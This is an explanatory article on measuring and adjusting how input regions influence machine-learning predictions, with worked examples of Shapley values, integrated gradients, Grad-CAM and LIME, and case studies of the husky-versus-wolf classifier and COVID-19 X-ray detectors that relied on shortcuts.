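# Measuring and adjusting the influence of input regions on machine learning predictions

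## How an input region's influence is measured and changed

A machine learning model turns an input, such as a photograph or a written prompt, into an output, such as a label, a probability or the next word of a reply. Input attribution estimates how much each part of one input contributed to one output. Developers use it mostly to find mistakes that don't show up in accuracy figures. For instance, a classifier may recognise boats by the water around them, and so do well on photographs of boats at sea but badly on a photograph of a boat in a shed. Researchers use the term *shortcut* for a cue like this, which predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the intended task. Developers who find a shortcut usually want to reduce its contribution. A second family of methods is designed to do this, and some of them can also increase a contribution.

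Terminology varies between papers, so this section defines the terms it uses. A *region* is a part of one input that the analyst treats as a unit, such as a patch of an image, a sentence in a prompt, or a single token (a word or piece of a word that a language model processes as one item). A *region score*, which most papers call an attribution, is a number that a named method gives for how much a region contributed to a prediction. A *heat map* shows region scores as colours over the input. *Influence* is the change in the output when someone removes, replaces or reweights the region. (Another literature studies the influence of training examples on a model, which is a different quantity.) Much of the trouble in this field comes from confusing region scores, which are calculated with a formula, with influence, which one can observe by running the model again.

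### Removing a region

Many scoring methods compare the model's output with a region present and with it removed. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) identifies 26 such methods and describes their differences as three choices: how the method removes a region, which aspect of the model's behaviour it records (such as the probability of a class or the size of the error), and how it combines the results of many removals into one number per region. The paper relates this approach to ordinary counterfactual reasoning, in which people judge a cause by imagining the same situation without it.

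Removing a region from an image means replacing it with something else, because an image classifier expects a full grid of pixels. The replacement is called the *baseline*. Practitioners use grey or black pixels, a blurred copy of the image, or pixels from other images. With text, they often just delete the words. None of these choices is neutral, since covering a dog's face with a grey square also adds a grey square to the image. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) points out that the output may then fall simply because the network was never trained on such an image. Filling the hole with realistic content from an image generator avoids this problem but adds a second model, whose errors affect the scores.

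### Occlusion and Shapley values

The simplest scoring method, leave-one-out occlusion, replaces one region at a time with the baseline and records how far the output drops:

$$\text{occlusion}_i = f(x) - f(x_{-i})$$

Here $f(x)$ is the output on the intact input, usually the score for one class, and $x_{-i}$ is the same input with region $i$ at its baseline. For an image, the analyst slides a grey patch across the picture and reruns the classifier at each position, which takes one run per region. The result is easy to interpret because it is the influence of one particular edit, but it doesn't measure the influence of editing two regions at once.

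Shapley values take those other edits into account. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 as a way of dividing the payoff of a cooperative game among its players, and in attribution the regions take the place of the players. Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ regions, and let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the regions in a subset $S$ are present and the rest sit at the baseline. The Shapley value of region $i$ is

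$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

The bracket is the change in output when region $i$ joins the subset $S$. The fraction in front of it is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ in a random ordering of the regions. The Shapley value of region $i$ is therefore the average change in output when $i$ is restored, taken over all possible orders of restoring the regions to the baseline one at a time. Sarpong and Commey (2026) observe in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that occlusion keeps only the term in which every other region is already present. The Shapley values of all the regions add up to the difference between the full output and the baseline output, which occlusion scores need not do.

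An exact calculation has to cover $2^n$ subsets, which is generally out of reach beyond about 20 regions. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, a family of methods for approximating Shapley values. Its general-purpose version, Kernel SHAP, runs the model on a sample of present-and-absent patterns and fits a *surrogate model* to the results, that is, a simple model that imitates the complex one and whose coefficients one can read as scores:

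$$g(z)=\phi_0+\sum_{i}\phi_i z_i$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if region $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent. The regression gives some patterns more weight than others, and Lundberg and Lee proved that one specific weighting makes the coefficients equal the Shapley values once every pattern is in the sample. (LIME, an older method, fits the same kind of surrogate with other weights.) Absent regions need a rule too. SHAP's definition averages over the values that they might take given the regions that are present, whereas Kernel SHAP in practice usually treats the regions as independent of one another, which neighbouring patches of a photograph are not.

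### An example by hand

Suppose an input has three regions, A, B and C, each either present (1) or absent (0), and a model computes

$$f = 2A + \max(B, C)$$

Regions B and C might be two copies of the same caption in different corners of a picture. One copy raises the output, and adding the second doesn't change it further. The output is 3 with all three regions present and 0 with all three absent.

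Removing A lowers the output from 3 to 1, so occlusion gives A a score of 2. Removing B leaves the output at 2 + max(0, 1) = 3, so B scores 0, and C scores 0 for the same reason. The scores add up to 2, which leaves one unit of the output unaccounted for.

For the Shapley values, the regions can be put back in six orders. The table lists how much each region adds to the output when it is put back.

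| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| B, A, C | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| C, B, A | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both sets of scores are correct, but they differ because B and C are redundant. Removing B alone doesn't change the prediction, so occlusion gives B a score of zero. The Shapley value also averages over cases where C is already missing, and in those cases B contributes a full unit.

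The difference matters when someone acts on the scores. If a developer deletes B because it scored 0.5, the output stays at 3, although the surrogate 2A + 0.5B + 0.5C predicts 2.5. Deleting both B and C because occlusion scored each at zero lowers the output to 2. Deleting B alone also raises C's score to 1 under either method, so the table is out of date after a single edit.

Redundancy has the same effect on measures of how much a feature helps prediction across a whole dataset. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, describe a chain in which X₁ determines X₂, X₂ determines X₃, and X₃ determines the outcome, each up to some noise. X₁ adds no information about the outcome once X₃ is known, but its Shapley value is above zero because it helps when X₂ and X₃ are both missing. *MinShap* (2026) presents this as a trade-off between Shapley values, which are stable but do not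 reveal which features are redundant, and methods that test each feature given all the others, which do reveal it but can be unstable.

When regions affect a prediction only in combination, a region's Shapley value can differ from how much the output changes when that region is set to its average value. *Shapley Sets* (2023) gives the example of X₁ + 2X₂X₃, where each input is 1 and has an average value of 0. Every input gets a Shapley value of 1. Setting X₁ to 0 lowers the output by 1, but setting either X₂ or X₃ to 0 lowers it by 2 because the whole product becomes 0.

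A Shapley value of 0 does not show that a region has no influence. For example, a model might output 1 when exactly one of two regions is present and 0 otherwise. When the input contains both, each region contributes 1 if it is added first and -1 if it is added second, so both Shapley values are 0, although deleting either region changes the output from 0 to 1. Raskutti and colleagues describe this kind of cancellation for a causal version of the Shapley value, but say they know of no work showing that it is frequent.

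### Scores from gradients

Occlusion and Shapley values need only the model's outputs. An analyst who can also see inside the model has cheaper options. The *input gradient*,

$$\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

is the rate at which the output changes when one input value, such as the brightness of a pixel, moves by a tiny amount. Backpropagation, the procedure that supplies gradients for training neural networks, delivers this number for every pixel in one backward pass, and adding up its absolute size over a region's pixels gives a region score. The weakness lies in "tiny". Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, although the input is the whole reason why the output is 1. This flattening, or saturation, also happens in trained networks, and an important region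 can then get a gradient close to zero.

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed *integrated gradients* as the repair. The method collects gradients all the way from the baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In practice, the analyst changes the baseline into the input in small steps and computes the gradient at each step. Each pixel's score is its average gradient multiplied by its total change. For the function that flattens at 1, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average is one half, and multiplying it by 2 gives 1, the full change in the output. The pixel scores add up to $f(x)-f(x')$, as Shapley values do. Typically, 20 to 300 gradient computations are enough.

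Integrated gradients scores depend on the choice of baseline. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with a model that multiplies two numbers, both equal to 1. Against a baseline of (0, 0), each number scores one half. Against (1, 0), the first scores 0 and the second scores 1, because only the second differs from its baseline value. For images, Sundararajan and colleagues recommended an all-black baseline because most classifiers give a near-zero output for a black picture. Sarpong and Commey consider a zero baseline almost always wrong for images and prefer a blurred or average one. The formula shows one problem with a black baseline. If a pixel is black in both the picture and the baseline, $x_i-x'_i$ is zero, so the pixel scores zero however much the model depends on it.

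Integrated gradients and Shapley values can also differ when they use the same baseline. For a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs, with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of 0 for both, integrated gradients attribute the whole output to the 1, while Shapley values attribute half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced integrated gradients, still called it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result.

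*Grad-CAM*, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, stops the gradient partway down, before it reaches the pixels. It applies to convolutional networks, a kind of image model that slides small filters over the picture and builds up a stack of *feature maps*, each of them a coarse grid that records where some visual pattern occurs. The method has two steps:

$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

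$A^k$ is the $k$-th feature map in the last convolutional layer, $Z$ is the number of cells in the grid, and $y^c$ is the network's score for class $c$. The weight $\alpha_k^c$ is an average gradient that measures how strongly the feature map's pattern as a whole raises that score. The heat map $L^c$ is the sum of the feature maps multiplied by these weights. The ReLU function sets negative totals to zero because the heat map is meant to show only evidence for the class. In VGG and AlexNet the grid has 14 by 14 cells, and stretching the heat map over the photograph produces soft blobs.

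Selvaraju and colleagues found Grad-CAM maps very similar to occlusion maps, with far less computation, since they need only one forward pass and part of a backward pass. However, the averaging step loses information. If a pattern counts for the class on the left of the picture and against it on the right, the average may be near zero, and the pattern is then missing from the map even though the network uses it. A later variant called HiResCAM drops the averaging, which Sarpong and Commey describe as correcting a known failure. Grad-CAM's values also do not add up to the output, so they are better read as a ranking of locations than as shares of a total.

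### Faithfulness and plausibility

These methods often disagree on real models. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation). They argue that a disagreement is informative about the model only if the methods share a baseline and a definition of absence, because otherwise the methods measure different quantities. That is fair, but a developer who has only one heat map still has to decide whether to trust it.

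Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers regularly confuse *faithfulness*, which is how well the region scores match what the model uses, with *plausibility*, which is how well they match what people think the model should use. A heat map that covers the dog is a plausible explanation of the label "dog" even if the classifier did not rely on the dog. They argue that human judgement can measure only plausibility, because anyone who could tell at a glance that an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

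They imagine a tool that highlights random content words when a text classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the better-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights would reveal nothing about how the classifier reached its answer. Their more serious example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with convincing-looking reasons that played no part in the prediction. They suggest that this kind of explanation may be the worst case.

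The common test of faithfulness is to erase the regions with the highest scores and check whether the prediction changes. This test also needs a baseline, and *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of attribution methods is highly sensitive to what replaces the erased pixels. Redundancy between regions also complicates the test. In the A, B, C model, erasing B leaves the output at 3, which would count against the Shapley value of 0.5. Erasing B and C together lowers the output by 1, which would count against the two zeros from occlusion. Anyone who calls a score faithful should therefore specify the edit whose effect it is supposed to predict. Jacovi and Goldberg argue for judging faithfulness by degree, since a method may be accurate enough for one model or kind of input and fail on another. They expect that no method will ever be faithful for all models and inputs.

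### Attention in a transformer

Large language models are transformers, an architecture that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for translation. Information passes from one token to another through a mechanism called attention, which gives practitioners a convenient place to intervene.

The model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. By multiplying it with learned matrices, the model derives three further vectors: a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. Roughly speaking, the query encodes what kind of information would be useful at that position, the key encodes what kind of information the position has to offer, and the value is the information itself. The *attention score* between token $i$ and token $j$ compares the query of $i$ with the key of $j$:

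$$s_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

where $d_k$ is the length of the vectors. The softmax function turns the scores for token $i$ into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output for token $i$ is the weighted sum of the values:

$$a_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}},\qquad o_i=\sum_j a_{ij}v_j$$

With scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three tokens, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Setting the first score to minus infinity reduces its weight to 0 and raises the other two to 0.73 and 0.27. Vaswani and colleagues used this method to stop their model from drawing on words it had not yet produced, and it can hide any other token too. Smaller changes to a score adjust the weights without hiding a token. For example, raising the second score from 1 to 2 increases its weight from 0.24 to 0.47 and reduces the first token's weight from 0.67 to 0.47. The weights must add up to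 1, so increasing one token's weight reduces the total left for the others.

Each layer of a transformer runs several of these calculations in parallel. Each calculation is called a *head* and has its own matrices, so different heads can capture different relations between tokens. The original model had eight heads per layer, each using vectors of 64 numbers, and joined their results before passing them on.

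The attention weights a model computes may not reflect how much a region influences the prediction. Each weight is only the share of one token's value vector in one sum, and later steps may amplify or cancel that contribution. Sarpong and Commey cite work in which quite different attention patterns led to nearly the same prediction. After the first layer, the vector at each position also contains information from other positions, so hiding a token from the tenth layer onwards doesn't remove what other positions copied from it in the first nine.

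### Three places to intervene

A practitioner can change a region's influence by editing the input, the computation, or the model's weights (its learned numbers, as distinct from attention weights).

Editing the input means masking or deleting the region before the model runs. This requires no access to the model's internals and affects only one prediction. Occlusion uses the same operation, so the occlusion score for a given region and baseline equals the effect of editing that region with the same baseline.

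Editing the computation means leaving the input alone and changing numbers the model computes as it runs, such as an attention score or one cell of a feature map. Researchers call this *steering* when the aim is to change the output. It requires access to the model's internals, but it can adjust a region's influence by degrees, for example by halving or doubling it. The edit also lasts only for that run, so even if a company's software applies it to every input, the model itself stays the same.

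Retraining changes the model's weights. A developer might train the model further on pictures without the shortcut, or add a penalty for large input gradients inside a region that a person has marked as irrelevant. A marking of which regions should or should not count is called a *rationale mask*. The new weights affect every later input, including any for which the region would have been useful.

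The A, B, C model shows how different the results can be, starting from an output of 3.

| Place | Edit | New output | Effect on B and C | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Delete B | 3 | C now accounts for the whole unit | One prediction |
| Computation | Halve the internal value max(B, C) | 2.5 | Both lose influence, because the model has already merged them | One run |
| Weights | Retrain until the model computes 2A + C | 3 | B has no influence on any input | Every later prediction |

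Deleting B and retraining the model away from B both leave the output at 3, so a developer cannot tell from the output on this input whether the retraining worked. More data of the same kind may not help. If B and C always appear together in the training set, then 2A + B, 2A + C and 2A + max(B, C) fit it equally well, and so does a model that averages B and C. Raskutti and colleagues describe a similar case in which two inputs are identical. Either one alone predicts the outcome perfectly, but a model that averages them depends on both. The developer needs inputs in which B appears without C, or C without B, to find out which of these models training produced.

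## Image segments and the husky and wolf classifier

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using 20 photographs, deliberately chosen so that every wolf stood in front of snow and no husky did. The classifier was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features of the input and turns the sum into a probability. Its features came from an early layer of Google's Inception image network. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, pose or position.

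### What the students saw

The 27 participants were graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Each first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions, eight of them correct. The two mistakes were a wolf without snow, which the classifier labelled a husky, and a husky in snow, which it labelled a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with the segments that had contributed to each prediction, and answered the questions again. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

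| | Before seeing the segments | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The segments probably helped these students identify the cue, but how much is unclear. The ten photographs already contained a strong hint, since the classifier's two mistakes were the only two pictures in which animal and background didn't match. Seventeen students distrusted the classifier before they saw any segments. Ribeiro and colleagues describe no comparison group that looked at the photographs twice without segments, so some of the change may come from answering the same questions again. They also didn't repeat the exercise with a trustworthy classifier, which would have shown whether people lose trust only when they should. They chose students who knew about misleading correlations because the task required it, and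 they acknowledge that the sample was small.

Ribeiro and colleagues did not try to repair the husky classifier, but they did try to repair a text classifier that relied partly on irrelevant words such as "Posting" to separate posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. Crowd workers without machine learning expertise marked words for deletion, and retraining without those words raised accuracy on web pages from another source. Three rounds of this took about 11 minutes in all. The method doesn't carry over easily to photographs, because a segment exists in only one picture, while a word is the same feature in every document.

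### How LIME scores segments

The highlighted segments came from LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in the same paper. It needs only the model's outputs. An algorithm first cuts the picture into segments, usually patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours, which most papers call superpixels. The analyst then makes many copies of the picture, hides a random selection of segments in each, and runs the classifier on every copy. Copies that resemble the original count for more in the last step, which fits a linear surrogate model with one weight per segment. Those weights are the region scores. Formally, LIME looks for the surrogate

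$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\ \sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2+\Omega(g)$$

Here $x$ is the original picture, $f$ is the classifier's output for one class, and $G$ is the set of linear models. Each $z$ is an altered copy of the picture, and $z'$ records its visible segments as ones and its hidden segments as zeros. The closeness weight is $\pi_x(z)=\exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls as distance grows. The last term, $\Omega(g)$, penalises complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues made it infinite for any surrogate with more than $K$ non-zero weights, so that a person would have to look at no more than $K$ segments. Solving the problem exactly is intractable, so they chose the $K$ segments with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes small weights to zero, and then fitted the weights by least squares.

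The standard software works a little differently (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021, *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*). It makes 1,000 copies of the image and hides each segment with a probability of one half in each copy. It then fits weights to all the segments with ridge regression, which shrinks weights without setting them to zero, and usually displays the five segments with the highest positive weights.

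Suppose the husky photograph has three segments: snow on the left, snow on the right, and the dog. The classifier gives "wolf" a probability of 0.9 when both patches of snow are visible and 0.1 otherwise. For simplicity, let a copy's closeness weight halve with each hidden segment. There are only eight possible copies, so the analyst can use them all.

| Left snow | Right snow | Dog | Closeness weight | Classifier | Surrogate |
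|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.1 | 0.28 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.1 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 0.1 | 0.28 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0.1 | 0.28 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 | 0.1 | -0.26 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 0.1 | -0.26 |

The best linear fit is

$$g=-0.256+0.533\,(\text{left snow})+0.533\,(\text{right snow})+0\,(\text{dog})$$

LIME would correctly highlight the snow and leave out the dog. The sizes of the scores are less reliable. Hiding either patch of snow from the full picture lowers the output by 0.8, not by 0.53, and with no snow visible the surrogate predicts a negative probability. A sum of separate contributions cannot represent the fact that the two patches work only together. The surrogate still accounts for 80% of the weighted variation in the classifier's outputs ($R^2 = 0.8$). *Non-identifiability of Explanations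 from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) notes that LIME's explanations are meaningful only if the surrogate comes close to the model's predictions. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested showing users an estimate of the fit along with the explanation. They also noted that no set of segments can explain a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro".

### Cutting the picture differently

In the illustration, a segment containing all the snow would score 0.8 if the fit were perfect. If the snow were split between two segments and all copies counted equally, each half would score 0.40. Garreau and Mardaoui studied a detector that outputs 1 only when a whole shape is visible. They found that if the shape is spread over $p$ segments and the copies count about equally, each of those segments scores about $1/2^{p-1}$. With four segments, each scores one eighth, and all four together score only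 one half. The scores fall this way even when only a sliver of the shape lies in the extra segment. If a segmentation algorithm breaks up an important cue, the pieces can therefore score lower than a weaker cue contained in one segment.

In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with a shortcut that nobody had planted. They trained a classifier on RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned documents in 16 categories. Many of the pages carry identification codes that reveal the category, and earlier research had found that classifiers lose much of their accuracy when the codes are covered. Telnoff and colleagues ran LIME with two standard segmentation algorithms, Quickshift and SLIC, and with boxes that text-recognition software had drawn around the writing. In a sample of 60 pages, LIME ranked the code first on 15 when it used the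 text boxes. With SLIC, it ranked the code in the top five on only 5 of those 15 pages. On the other 10, the code's average rank was about 39, because SLIC had merged the small code with the background around it. The comparison includes only pages where LIME had found the code using text boxes, so it doesn't show how often SLIC finds codes that the text boxes miss.

The text boxes also gave steadier results. Telnoff and colleagues repeated LIME with new random copies and compared the rankings of segments. The average rank correlation was 0.43 for Quickshift, 0.79 for SLIC and 0.93 for text boxes. A plain grid of 16 rectangles, which ignores what is on the page, reached 0.98, so part of the advantage comes from having fewer segments to score. The grid was less faithful than the text boxes, because the classifier's confidence fell more slowly when they hid the grid's highest-scoring segments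 first. The fit was mediocre throughout, with an $R^2$ of 0.22 for SLIC, 0.39 for Quickshift and 0.56 for text boxes.

### What hides a segment, and how many copies to make

Ribeiro and colleagues hid segments by covering them with grey. The standard LIME software instead fills each segment with its own average colour, which is a poor baseline for a nearly uniform segment because it barely changes the image. Under Garreau and Mardaoui's formulas, such a segment gets a score near zero even if the model depends on it. A patch of snow filled with its average colour is still a pale patch, so LIME might well have missed the snow in the husky photograph with the default setting.

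Choosing another colour for the hidden segments doesn't always help. Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, tried eight simple replacements, including black and several kinds of average colour, on a photograph that a classifier had labelled "band-aid". None of these ranked the band-aid first, but the paper's own method did. It uses inpainting, which fills the hidden segments with content from an image generator. In another photograph, the generator at first recreated three hidden rose hips from slivers of red at the edges of the hidden area. Lindl and colleagues solved this by hiding a few extra pixels around each segment. Ranking the band-aid first is plausible, but there is less evidence that it is faithful for this photograph, mainly an input gradient that highlighted the same area.

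Random sampling also makes LIME's heat maps vary. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) shows heat maps of the same picture that differ visibly between random seeds. They differ less with inpainting, but these examples come from the pictures where inpainting helped most.

More copies make the scores better, but the gain is small beyond about 400. Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, compared more than 300 combinations of segmentation, sampling and scoring formula on 1,000 photographs. They covered each picture step by step, once starting with the lowest-scoring pixels and once with the highest, and took the difference in the classifier's average confidence. A larger difference means more faithful scores. With about 49 segments per picture, LIME reached 6.8 points from 50 random copies,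 24.1 from 400 and 25.8 from several thousand. Fifty copies are too few because the surrogate then has about as many unknown weights as data points. Hiding one segment at a time also takes about 50 copies, and it scored 13.3. At 400 random copies, LIME, SHAP and two simpler averages scored between 22.3 and 24.1, so the choice of formula mattered little.

### Segments from newer models

Since 2023, researchers have increasingly replaced colour-based segments with those from Segment Anything (SAM), a Meta model that outlines whole objects and their parts. In *Explain Any Concept*, Sun, Ma and colleagues combined SAM with a more flexible surrogate, a small neural network that reused the classifier's final layer. They trained this network afresh for every picture and used it to estimate Shapley values for the segments, a calculation that took more than 24 hours per picture with the original classifier.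 They then added the segments to a blank picture in order of importance and tracked the classifier's confidence. On the photograph collection ImageNet, its confidence averaged 83.4%, against 76.6% for LIME with SLIC segments. Some of this gain came from the surrogate, since in a separate comparison within their method, the average was 78.1% with a linear surrogate and 81.8% with the neural network.

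Larger segments may have an advantage in tests of this kind, since a single one can restore a whole object. In *Beyond Pixels*, Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024) therefore adjusted four older algorithms to produce about as many segments as SAM, roughly 21 per picture, and ran LIME with each. Removing the highlighted segments changed the prediction in 72 of 100 pictures with SAM, compared with 33 to 44 for the older algorithms. But when only the highlighted segments remained, the prediction stayed the same in 77 pictures with SAM and 79 with the best older algorithm. Knab and colleagues asked 87 crowd workers to rate the explanations from 1 to 5. SAM averaged 4.16 and the next best algorithm 3.25, though these ratings measure plausibility, not faithfulness. SAM can do worse than older algorithms where recognising the relevant parts takes specialist knowledge.

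Hasić's *Towards Explainable Image Classification* (2025) introduced Any Segment Explanation, which doesn't use a surrogate. The method scores a SAM segment by adding the rise in output when the segment appears alone on the baseline to the fall in output when it is removed from the full picture. It took 1.6 seconds per picture, against 60 for Explain Any Concept, and did better in seven of eight comparisons. Adding a segment on its own also reveals some redundant cues that ordinary occlusion misses, such as one of two identical captions. Hasić notes that the method doesn't otherwise account for how segments depend on one another.

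*Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) presents a classifier that computes its class scores from SAM segments, so a developer can read off each segment's contribution without a surrogate model. The method requires training a new classifier and doesn't explain one that is already in use.

People can also choose the segments themselves. *LIMEcraft* (2021) lets a user outline an area by hand, such as a skin lesion, because automatic segmentation often fails on noisy pictures and partly hidden objects. *SAM 3* (2025) can find everything in a picture that matches a short phrase, such as "yellow school bus". A developer who suspected that the classifier relied on snow could presumably type "snow", hide the areas SAM 3 outlines and run the classifier again. This only helps someone who already suspects snow, and 15 of the 27 students had not mentioned it before LIME highlighted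 it.

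## Chest X-rays and what heat maps showed developers and doctors

In 2020, developers of COVID-19 detectors accidentally created a shortcut similar to the snow that Ribeiro and colleagues had deliberately planted in the husky experiment. Several teams took chest X-rays of infected patients from one collection and those of uninfected patients from another. Any systematic difference between the collections then predicted the label perfectly, so a network could do well by learning where a picture came from. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks on such data to find out what they relied on. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in 2021, according to the University of Washington's Allen School (2021). The networks are old now, but the experiment is still instructive because the researchers followed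 up their heat maps by editing the pictures.

### The drop at other hospitals

DeGrave and colleagues assembled two datasets from four public collections.

| Dataset | Label | Collection | X-rays | Patients | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | COVID-19 | GitHub-COVID | 408 | 262 | Figures in scientific papers and other web sources |
| I | No COVID-19 | ChestX-ray14 | 112,120 | 30,805 | One hospital in the United States |
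| II | COVID-19 | BIMCV-COVID-19+ | 1,596 | 1,015 | Several hospitals around Valencia, Spain |
| II | No COVID-19 | PadChest | 96,270 | 63,939 | One hospital in Valencia |

Dataset I resembles the data used for the published detectors. Dataset II was meant to be fairer, since its two halves came from the same region and the same research team published both. The main network was DenseNet-121, a convolutional network that several of the published detectors also used.

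Networks trained on Dataset I performed well on new X-rays from the same collections but lost half their predictive performance on Dataset II. Performance also dropped substantially when networks were trained on Dataset II and tested on Dataset I, so taking all the X-rays from one region had not solved the problem.

A drop like this can have causes other than a shortcut. Large networks may be especially prone to picking up accidental patterns, so DeGrave and colleagues tried a smaller network and a logistic regression, and found the same gap. The label might also mean different things in different datasets. Pictures in scientific papers probably show visible signs of the disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and an infected patient can have normal-looking lungs. The gap remained when they counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of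 COVID-19. They concluded that shortcuts were the best remaining explanation, but they couldn't tell from these tests what the shortcuts were.

### What the heat maps highlighted

To look for them, DeGrave and colleagues used Expected Gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines:

$$\phi_i(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D,\ \alpha\sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

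Here $D$ is a set of reference pictures, the COVID-19-negative X-rays from the training data, and $\alpha$ is a random position on the path from the reference picture $x'$ to the X-ray being explained. A pixel's score estimates its contribution to the difference between the output for this X-ray and the average output for the negative ones. Using real X-rays as references avoids the arbitrary choice of a black or grey baseline. However, the pictures along the path are blends of two patients' X-rays, and the network was not trained on such blends. The maps looked similar when the reference pictures came from the other dataset.

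Some maps highlighted the lungs, where a radiologist would look. Many also highlighted laterality markers, the letters that show the patient's left or right side. The style of these markers differed between the collections. Other highlighted regions included the edges of the image, the outline of the heart, the diaphragm, and arrows and annotations that occurred only in the GitHub-COVID pictures. In one positive X-ray, the strongest scores were in the bottom corners, outside the lungs, and in another, only the diaphragm was highlighted.

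These maps gave the developers good reasons for suspicion, but a heat map shows where a cue is without identifying it. A bright image border could reflect how the patient stood, whether the X-rays passed through the body from front to back or back to front, or how software had processed the file. A highlighted lung could mean that the network had detected disease or a difference in contrast there. The scores also don't directly measure how the output would change if someone replaced the marker.

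### Testing the suspects

DeGrave and colleagues therefore changed the pictures. They first trained a CycleGAN, a pair of image generators in which $G$ turns negative X-rays into positive-looking ones and $F$ does the reverse. Two further networks try to distinguish the generated pictures from real ones, and the generators learn to fool them. An additional penalty discourages changes that the other generator cannot undo:

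$$L_{\text{cyc}}=\mathbb{E}_X\,\lVert F(G(X))-X\rVert_1+\mathbb{E}_Y\,\lVert G(F(Y))-Y\rVert_1$$

where $X$ is a negative X-ray and $Y$ a positive one. Without this penalty, $G$ could turn every patient into the same convincing positive X-ray. With it, the before and after pictures show the same patient, and the differences between them suggest what separates the two groups.

The generators changed the opacity of the lungs, as COVID-19 does, which shows that the data contained some genuine signs of disease. They also frequently added or removed laterality markers and annotations, and changed the brightness of the image borders. The original classifiers reliably assigned the edited images to the new class, so the combined edits altered features that the classifiers relied on. Because the generators changed the lungs, markers and borders all at once, their edits can't show how much each region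 contributed. A generator may also leave faint traces that affect a classifier's prediction.

In a simpler edit that isolated one region, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the laterality markers between a positive and a negative X-ray and measured the change in log odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$ for a predicted probability $p$. For comparison, they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, since pasting in any rectangle might change a network's prediction.

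In the positive picture, the new marker lowered the log odds by 5.63, dividing the odds of COVID-19 by about 280. None of the random swaps lowered them as much. In the negative picture, the marker raised the log odds by 13.85, multiplying the odds by about a million. The classifier would now give a patient whose odds had been one in a million about an even chance of having COVID-19. The reported *p*-value of 0.005 means four of the 1,000 random swaps raised the output even more, so the marker was probably not the only strong cue other than the disease itself.

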